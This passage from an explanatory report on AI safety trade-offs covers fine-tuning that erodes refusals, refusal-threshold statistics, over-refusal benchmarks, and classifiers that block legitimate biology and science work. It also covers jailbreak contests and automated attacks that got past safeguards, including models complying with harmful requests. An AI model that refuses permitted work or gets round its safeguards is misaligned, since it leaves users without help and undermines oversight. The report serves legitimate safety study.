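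These experiments compared finished models, so they did not test the fourth-power law, which would require measuring the loss at several points in one run. The evidence that only a few directions are sensitive is also limited. The proposers estimated F from 100 safe answers, so their estimate could not reveal more than 100 directions. Guo and colleagues provided a more informative comparison, using 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. A single direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which may explain part of the difference.

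### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found a much more abrupt loss of safety when they changed models' weights at random. They moved four chat models in random directions, by up to half the size of the weights, and tested 80 harmful requests at each distance. Harmful answers stayed rare near the original model and then rose almost in a single step, while Llama 2 7B's accuracy on three MMLU subjects declined gradually. They call the safe region the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defined it as the set of bounded random changes that keep the rate of harmful answers below a chosen threshold.

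The edge may be less sharp than it looks. Peng and colleagues took about 20 measurements along each direction, so a steep slope narrower than about 5% of the weights' size would look like a step. In their main test, they also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, which would include the gibberish the model wrote at the largest distances.

But some models lost their safety while they could still write and reason. At half the maximum distance in one direction, Llama 2 7B still solved an arithmetic problem but complied with a request about computer viruses. At the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the request but failed the arithmetic problem.

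Fine-tuning can erode safety quickly despite the basin, because training may move the model in sensitive directions that random changes barely touch. Developers therefore cannot rely on a fixed distance from the original model as a safe stopping point. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version, but basin width measures resistance to random changes, not how long either model can train safely.

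Protecting the sensitive directions may not be enough either. In 2025, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reported no set of directions that governed safety alone in five open models. Directions that amplified safe behaviour also amplified unsafe behaviour. This result is compatible with the fourth-power theory, because safety can depend on a few directions that other abilities also use. But if the directions are shared, blocking changes in them would also block some useful learning. Similarly, methods that keep safety updates away from ability directions would block some safety learning.

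### LoRA and SafeLoRA

The parameters that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds to a frozen weight matrix W form two thin matrices, B and A:

new weights = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 16, B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA prevented much of the loss of refusals on the smallest dataset, but harmful answers became more common as the dataset grew. LoRA also kept MMLU accuracy within 4 points of the original. It did better than full fine-tuning on both safety and knowledge, but these scores don't measure whether the LoRA models learned the new material equally well. Plaut's tool-using agents, which kept most of their safety through later training, were also trained with LoRA.

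SafeLoRA corrects a LoRA update after training. It subtracts the weights of the base model, which was trained only to predict text, from those of the aligned chat model, and treats the difference as the safe direction of change. Where the update differs too much from its projection onto this direction, SafeLoRA uses the projection instead. The method needs no extra data or training. However, the difference between the two models also reflects the chat model's training in following instructions, so it does not isolate safety.

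In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA and SafeLoRA on both accuracy and harmfulness. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models on four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each of five epochs. They gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful prompts and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

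Each cell in the table gives accuracy first and then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and dataset | Original | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
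| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

SafeLoRA improved the measured frontier in some cases and made it worse in others. For the Llama models, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint was always safer and less accurate than the LoRA checkpoint, but with Llama 8B, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave more harmful answers than LoRA on Science10k and BoolQ. With Qwen 8B on Science10k, both SafeLoRA checkpoints were less safe and less accurate than LoRA. On GSM8K, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was safer and more accurate than LoRA for both Qwen models, possibly because the correction removed some overfitting. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* also reports that two protective methods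 can worsen the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data.

In the Llama 8B results on GSM8K, the accuracy lost per point of safety gained varied widely. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint had a harmful-answer rate 3.75 percentage points lower than LoRA's and was only 0.7 points less accurate. Compared with that checkpoint, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint lowered the harmful-answer rate by another 0.7 points but was 18 points less accurate. That further reduction is about 13 prompts out of 1,840 and could be chance, especially since this checkpoint had the lowest rate of 20 candidates. A fairer comparison would also include the safest checkpoint from ordinary LoRA.

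The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the original models partly because they had learned the expected answer format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that small differences in format could have led them to underestimate performance.

### Incoherent answers and when to stop

Some models trained on ARC or BoolQ came to use the short answer format for every prompt. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence. Llama Guard judged that answer and many single-letter answers unsafe, although they gave no help. The 48.7% harmful-answer rate for Qwen 4B after LoRA training on ARC therefore probably reflects lost ability more than lost safety.

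For this reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues flag checkpoints whose answers have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, here GPT-2. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes a similar failure in Granite Guardian, a model that screens content for other systems. After harmless fine-tuning, its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all of its outputs were ambiguous. A faulty screening model is dangerous even if it has not learned to approve harmful content.

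The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. A model can also comply with a questionable request without causing harm, by giving safe information. For Llama 1B, the rates of compliance and harmful answers sometimes moved in opposite directions during training.

In most of these LoRA runs, harmful answers increased in the first one or two epochs and then became less common, while accuracy usually peaked in the last epoch. Stopping as soon as accuracy looks acceptable could therefore leave a model near its least safe point. Guo and colleagues' results are a reason to test safety soon after training begins, and the fourth-power argument is a reason to keep testing throughout. Because harmful answers later became less common, it also makes sense to compare all saved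 checkpoints before choosing one.

A developer can set a limit on harmful answers in advance, discard incoherent checkpoints and choose the most accurate one within the limit. For Llama 8B on GSM8K, a developer with a 5% limit would choose the SafeLoRA checkpoint with 67.8% accuracy from those in the table. With a 3% limit, only the checkpoint with 49.7% accuracy would remain. The test also needs enough prompts to check the limit. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, a test with 80 prompts will find no harmful answers about 45% of the time. The chosen checkpoint needs a final test on new prompts, because choosing among many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance on the old prompts.

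## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

A developer who restores a model's eroded refusals needs to measure how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The two rates tend to rise together because the model's only evidence of what the user will do with its answer is the wording of the request, and some harmless requests sound worse than some harmful ones.

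### Refusal as a threshold on estimated risk

A simple way to describe the problem comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Suppose a chat model forms a risk estimate for each request and refuses whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold t. The estimates for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those for harmful requests follow a curve of the same width with mean d, so the separation d measures how well the model tells the two apart. Then:

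share of harmful requests refused = Φ(d − t)

share of harmless requests refused = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. To refuse 99% of harmful requests, the threshold has to be 2.33 below their mean. If the means are 2 apart, the threshold is −0.33, which is below the average harmless request, and the model refuses 63% of harmless requests. If the means are 4 apart, the threshold is 1.67 and the model refuses 5% of them. The table gives the share of harmless requests refused at three targets.

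| Separation d | Target: 90% of harmful requests refused | Target: 99% | Target: 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |

A stricter threshold moves the model to the right along its row, to another point on the same curve. If the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the curve itself shifts and the model moves down a column.

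The curve steepens quickly, though without a sudden jump. At a separation of 4, a model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has to refuse another 0.04% of harmless ones to catch another 0.01% of harmful ones. If it already refuses 99.9%, catching another 0.01% requires refusing another 0.8% of harmless requests, about twenty times as many.

Harmless requests also far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model with a separation of 4 and a target of refusing 99% of harmful requests would, out of a million requests, refuse 990 harmful ones and about 47,000 harmless ones. About 98% of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it would answer about 95% of harmless requests.

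### XSTest and OR-Bench

Tanwar and Atanasova tested their reward models on XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built in 2023 from 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab has collected responses from 81 models on its *XSTest* page and marks the test as saturated, meaning that current models' scores are bunched near the top.

In 2024, Cui, Chiang and colleagues released OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a smaller set of harmful prompts for comparison. Among the models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 between the two refusal rates.

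In the threshold model, the two refusal rates would rise together if all models had the same separation and differed only in strictness. If they differed only in separation and each had its threshold midway between the means, the rates would move in opposite directions. A model with a separation of 2 would refuse 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless prompts, and a model with a separation of 4 would refuse 98% and 2%. The correlation therefore suggests that the models of 2024 differed more in strictness than in separation. It does not show that any one of them had to refuse as many harmless prompts as it did.

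### Scores close to the ceiling

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, covering 56 models, on 1 December 2026. One of the index's five tests is a version of OR-Bench. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals.

A combined score keeps a model from ranking first by refusing everything, but it hides how the model trades off the two kinds of error. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for the rest. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7. A model with rates of 93% and 92% would get the same score, although it would refuse far fewer harmless requests and let through seven times as many harmful ones. Anyone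 choosing between the two models needs to see both rates.

The index covers requests that have no legitimate use and involve harms almost everyone condemns. It leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. Clearly harmful requests should be the easiest to separate from harmless ones, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles requests with both good and bad uses. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from filters around the proprietary models.

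Developers publish the separate rates in system cards, their reports on testing new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. In the table, "safe" is the share of harmful requests that the model declined or safely redirected. Anthropic measured safety and over-refusal through its programming interface (API) and on its chat site, claude.ai, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions).

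| Model | API: safe | API: over-refused | claude.ai: safe | claude.ai: over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% | 98.29% | 0.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% | 0.01% | – | – |

On the API, the models rank in almost the same order on both measures, as they did on OR-Bench. But their over-refusal rates span only 0.4 percentage points, or one harmless request in 250, and the gap between 0.01% and 0.03% is within the margin of error. These harmless prompts are too easy to show differences between the models that a user would notice.

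Comparing the API with the chat site is more informative because both use the same weights in different settings. The system prompt raised Fable 5's safety score by 1.6 points and its over-refusal by 0.5 points, though the effect varied by topic.

| Topic (Fable 5) | Safe, API → claude.ai | Over-refused, API → claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Disordered eating | 97.88% → 99.67% | 0.00% → 0.02% |
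| Suicide and self-harm | 99.34% → 99.95% | 0.00% → 0.45% |
| Child safety | 100% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.12% |

On disordered eating, the system prompt removed most of the unsafe answers and caused almost no extra refusals. On child safety, the API score was already perfect, so only over-refusal could change, and it changed by less than the margin of error.

Under the threshold model, Opus 4.8's two pairs of scores correspond to separations of 4.7 and 4.8, so its system prompt seems to make the threshold stricter while staying on nearly the same curve. Fable 5's correspond to 5.6 and 4.8. If its separation had stayed at 5.6, the safer setting would have raised over-refusal only to about 0.03%. The separation may have fallen because the new system prompt tells Fable 5 to decline certain details outright, such as drug doses, even when the user says the aim is to reduce harm. A blanket rule blocks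 some harmless requests that case-by-case judgement would allow. However, these estimates depend on the extreme tails of the bell curves, where the threshold model is least reliable.

Longer conversations leave much more room for improvement. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 58% of cases on the API and 96% on claude.ai. Anthropic provides no matching set of harmless conversations, so readers can't tell whether the higher rate on claude.ai came with more unnecessary caution.

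A tradeoff also appears when requests are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A stricter threshold for refusal would produce this result, although part of the gain could have come from better distinguishing malicious requests from harmless ones. On ordinary single requests, Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe responses, and its rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent Claude model.

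Figures from different cards are hard to compare. Anthropic changes its test prompts between releases, and OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 card that its values for older models may differ from those it published earlier. A half-point difference between two cards could therefore come entirely from changes in the test.

### Safe completions

A threshold on the request cannot separate harmless users from malicious ones when both would write the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for this reason. One example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered a neutrally worded version in full, but refused in one sentence when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give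 the specifications even for the neutral version, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

GPT-5's training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1:

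reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can be scored as helpful for doing what the user asked or for serving the user's underlying aims in another way, such as by explaining a risk. The table shows how the reward works, using invented scores for a request that could have a good or bad purpose.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
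| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, a severe violation gets no reward even if it is helpful, and a bare refusal gets little even if it is safe. The formula does not strictly limit harm, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the safety policy. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 would get 0.54, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. How often training rewards such borderline answers depends on how harshly the safety model scores small violations.

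Partial answers improve the tradeoff because they can give honest users more value than any mix of full answers and refusals with the same average harm. Suppose full instructions have a value of 10 to an honest user and an expected harm of 5, an overview has a value of 6 and an expected harm of 0.5, and a refusal scores 0 on both. To keep average harm at 0.5, a model that can only comply fully or refuse could comply with only one in ten such requests. Its average value would be 1, compared with 6 for a model that always gives the overview.

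Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

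| Apparent intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | about the same | small gain | higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | higher | small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | about the same | gain of over 1 point | 10 points higher |

In every row of the controlled comparison, one score rose and neither fell noticeably, which is evidence that the measured frontier shifted. The one exception among the subtopics was malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where safe completions were slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to low-severity violations.

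The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests comes mostly from more useful refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 on the scale, safety advice scores 2, and a suitable alternative can score 3. The gain does not mean that the model helped with the malicious part. The average leaves out unsafe answers, so it covers a different set of answers for each model.

OpenAI had meanwhile rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour so that general information it used to withhold now counted as safe. This change could inflate the safety scores of a model trained to give general information. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues asked people who had not seen the policy to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

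| Model | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the automatic grades. They also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training than after refusal training, so failures were milder and slightly rarer. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe completions were about half a point more helpful. On these prompts, 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

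Human checks matter here because automatic graders handle partial answers badly. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of 1,250 prompts and of GPT-4 and GPT-5.1's answers to them. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it caught 48% of the content people had marked as harmful, and people had marked only 23% of the content it flagged. Nearly half of the answer-grading errors they analysed involved educational or explanatory text. Safe completions often take that form, so an automatic grader may understate how safe they are.

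The human ratings also cover the severity and relevance of answers, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. About 89% of the harmful prompts received an answer less severe than the prompt. Of all the harmless answers, 91% were fully relevant, a category in which Hu and colleagues include refusals that give a reason and suggest something safer. Only 2.5% were generic refusals or otherwise irrelevant. In 40 cases, the answer was more harmful than the prompt. The prompt was harmless in 32 of these, so a filter that checks only the prompt would have passed them.

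### The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Other classifiers check for work on building frontier language models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older, weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. On the API, the request fails unless the developer has turned on this fallback.

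Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had set them to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the experiences of independent evaluators, who found much higher rates.

| What was counted | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
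|---|---|
| User sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | nearly 100% |

These figures can all be right. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity, and the classifiers trigger in all of those and in 1% of the rest. The overall trigger rate is then just under 5%. A typical user would hardly notice the classifiers, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks with checkable results, contains many science questions, so its trigger rate is closer to the biologist's.

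Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The test has 198 questions, so Fable 5 must have refused about 75 that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A developer who read only the index would underestimate how much the safeguards can reduce performance on science questions.

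The GPQA scores also show the value of the fallback. Like a safe completion, it adds an option between a full answer and a refusal. A user with a harmless request gets a weaker answer from Opus 4.8 instead of no answer, and someone with bad intentions gets only what Opus 4.8 can provide. The fallback probably also explains why Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in its system card. Anthropic ran that test with the fallback switched on, so an answer from Opus 4.8 would not count as a refusal.

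The loss of quality from the fallback is harder to estimate on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, and the second may have been harder. If Opus 4.8 took over on 35% of the tasks, a simple average would give a combined pass rate of 21.0%, but the combined rate was 22.0%, so the evaluators must have counted or weighted the two groups in some other way.

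In return for these losses, Fable 5 became much harder to misuse for cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out short offensive tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

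People trying to break the safeguards had limited success. A public contest on a similar set-up drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two successes on individual tasks and no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made more progress. Within hours it obtained answers to single harmful questions, and about two days later it could sometimes get through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. Because testing was still under way at launch, these results are better evidence of how much effort an attack needed in June than of whether the safeguards would hold.

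### Narrower blocks and vetted users

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 as of that date), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

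Under the threshold model, the 85% figure alone is not enough to establish an improvement. For example, a classifier with a separation of 2 that catches 99% of harmful requests also flags 63% of harmless ones. An 85% cut would reduce that 63% to 9%. If Anthropic had achieved this only by loosening the threshold, the classifier would catch 75% of harmful requests. To make the same cut and still catch 99%, Anthropic would have to raise the separation to about 3.6.

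Anthropic says it narrowed the margin of probably harmless content that its classifier had been blocking as a precaution. It also rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it to draw finer distinctions. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rates from before and after. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the change came from better separating harmful from harmless content and how much came from blocking less.

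Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, gives a cleaner measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two models have identical weights, so the classifiers account for the gap, and paddo notes that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model. When a classifier works well, the system's safety may therefore depend on the fallback model.

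Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable there. Its classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they triggered more readily than Opus 5's. A wider margin alone would have produced more false positives, so the decrease is some evidence that the classifiers became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

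Developers can also set different thresholds for different people. Anthropic keeps the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 but is expanding the programs through which organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). OpenAI instead tightens the threshold for some users, training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from those it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

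Suppose ordinary users send one harmful request in 1,000 and flagged users send one in 10. With a separation of 4 and a threshold of 2 for ordinary users, the model refuses 98% of their harmful requests and 2% of their harmless ones. If the relative weight of the two kinds of error is the same for both groups, the best threshold for flagged users is about 0.8. The model then refuses 99.9% of their harmful requests and 21% of their harmless ones. A single threshold for everyone would be too loose for flagged users or too strict for the rest. Knowing something about the user therefore shifts the system's overall frontier, even if the model classifies each request no more accurately. However, honest users whom the developer flags by mistake have 21% of their harmless requests refused instead of 2%.

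## Whether more capable models are safer

A better camera can make a robot both faster and safer. Among the tool-using agents that Plaut did not retrain, the more helpful ones tended to be safer. If more capable models were generally safer, ordinary progress in AI would reduce harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are by comparing 26 chat models on general ability and on a wide range of safety benchmarks.

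### Safety benchmarks that track ability

Ren and colleagues first reduced each model's general ability to one number. They collected its scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most between models:

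capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, 1.10 for Llama 3 8B and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings agree perfectly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows some of the results.

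| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used to study human oversight of AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
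| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | Avoids unethical acts in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a rise as progress in safety. A developer could report a better TruthfulQA score by training a larger model on more data, without doing any safety work. The computation used in training predicted the TruthfulQA ranking about as well as the capability score did, with a correlation of 83%.

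A developer has to beat the score that capability alone predicts to show that safety work succeeded. Suppose models at one level of ability usually score 60 on a safety benchmark and those at a higher level usually score 70. A new model at the higher level would need to score above 70, say 78, to provide evidence that safety work succeeded. A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. For example, a model with fewer misconceptions misleads its users less often, even if greater capability is the only reason it has fewer.

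The choice of formula can decide whether a property seems to improve with ability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score groups answers given with the same confidence and adds two averages over those groups. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which measures calibration, and the second is accuracy times the error rate. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared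 with only 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

The negative correlations need more caution. MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023, measures how well agents play games, how much they seek power and how much harm they do, so it can show when an agent succeeds by acting ruthlessly. Its three safety scores correlated with capability at between −46% and −53%. With 26 models, a true correlation anywhere from about −15% to −75% could produce such figures, and models from the same family are not independent observations. The safety scores also differed little between models, which a comparison of rankings does not show. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that more capable agents play less ethically.

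Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measurement. Extending the distinction gives three explanations of how capability could affect safety. Some safety depends on understanding a situation, which capability should improve. Some depends on a model holding back from harm it could do, and capability need not improve that restraint. And if training rewards violations, a more capable agent should get better at committing them.

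### Advice that is more useful but hardly safer

Advising people in danger should require understanding, because the adviser has to work out what they can safely do. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious answer. The requests only hint at those circumstances. In one, a North Korean teenager asks about a suspicious device, and models advised contacting the local authorities. People from the regions concerned checked 200 of the requests and recognised the situation in 94.5% of them.

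An AI judge scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. The Capability score measures whether the user could act on the advice, so it reflects task performance rather than general ability. The safety score averages two ratings, one for physical harm, such as injury or arrest, and one for social harm, such as punishment by a family or an employer. A higher safety score means a safer answer.

| Weaker → stronger model | Usable advice ("Capability") | Safety of the advice |
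|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.92 → 3.63 | 2.95 → 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.02 → 3.60 | 2.80 → 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 → 3.63 | 2.80 → 2.91 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.75 → 4.17 | 2.59 → 3.08 |

Opus 4.8's advice scored 0.71 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's on usability and 0.09 points lower on safety. If the difference between the two models' safety scores varies by about one point from request to request, the average difference over 400 requests has a typical random error of 0.05. The drop in safety may therefore be due to chance, but an error of that size is too small to have masked a safety gain anywhere near as large as the gain in usability.

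Scores for the 15 models tested by Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that safety rises slowly with capability, although the paper concludes that safety does not follow capability. The correlation between usability and safety scores is 0.92. Much of that comes from four weak models that score low on both, but the correlation among the other eleven is still about 0.65. In that group, each extra point of usability comes with about a quarter of a point of safety. The correlation is too weak to guarantee that the next model in a family will be safer than the last.

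One reason for the slow gain may be that detailed advice contains more steps that can go wrong. The four weakest models were safer than they were useful, and Iranmanesh and colleagues noticed that these models often said less. A vague answer may not recommend anything dangerous. The scoring could also contribute, because the judge based its usability score on constraints it could find in the request but rated harm against the full hidden situation. Advice could therefore be rated usable but unsafe because of a fact the request barely hinted at.

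OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the score for physical harm improved by 0.75 but the score for social harm by only 0.23. This fits Iranmanesh and colleagues' argument that people seldom write down the everyday constraints they live under, so models have little text to learn them from.

### How often agents cheat

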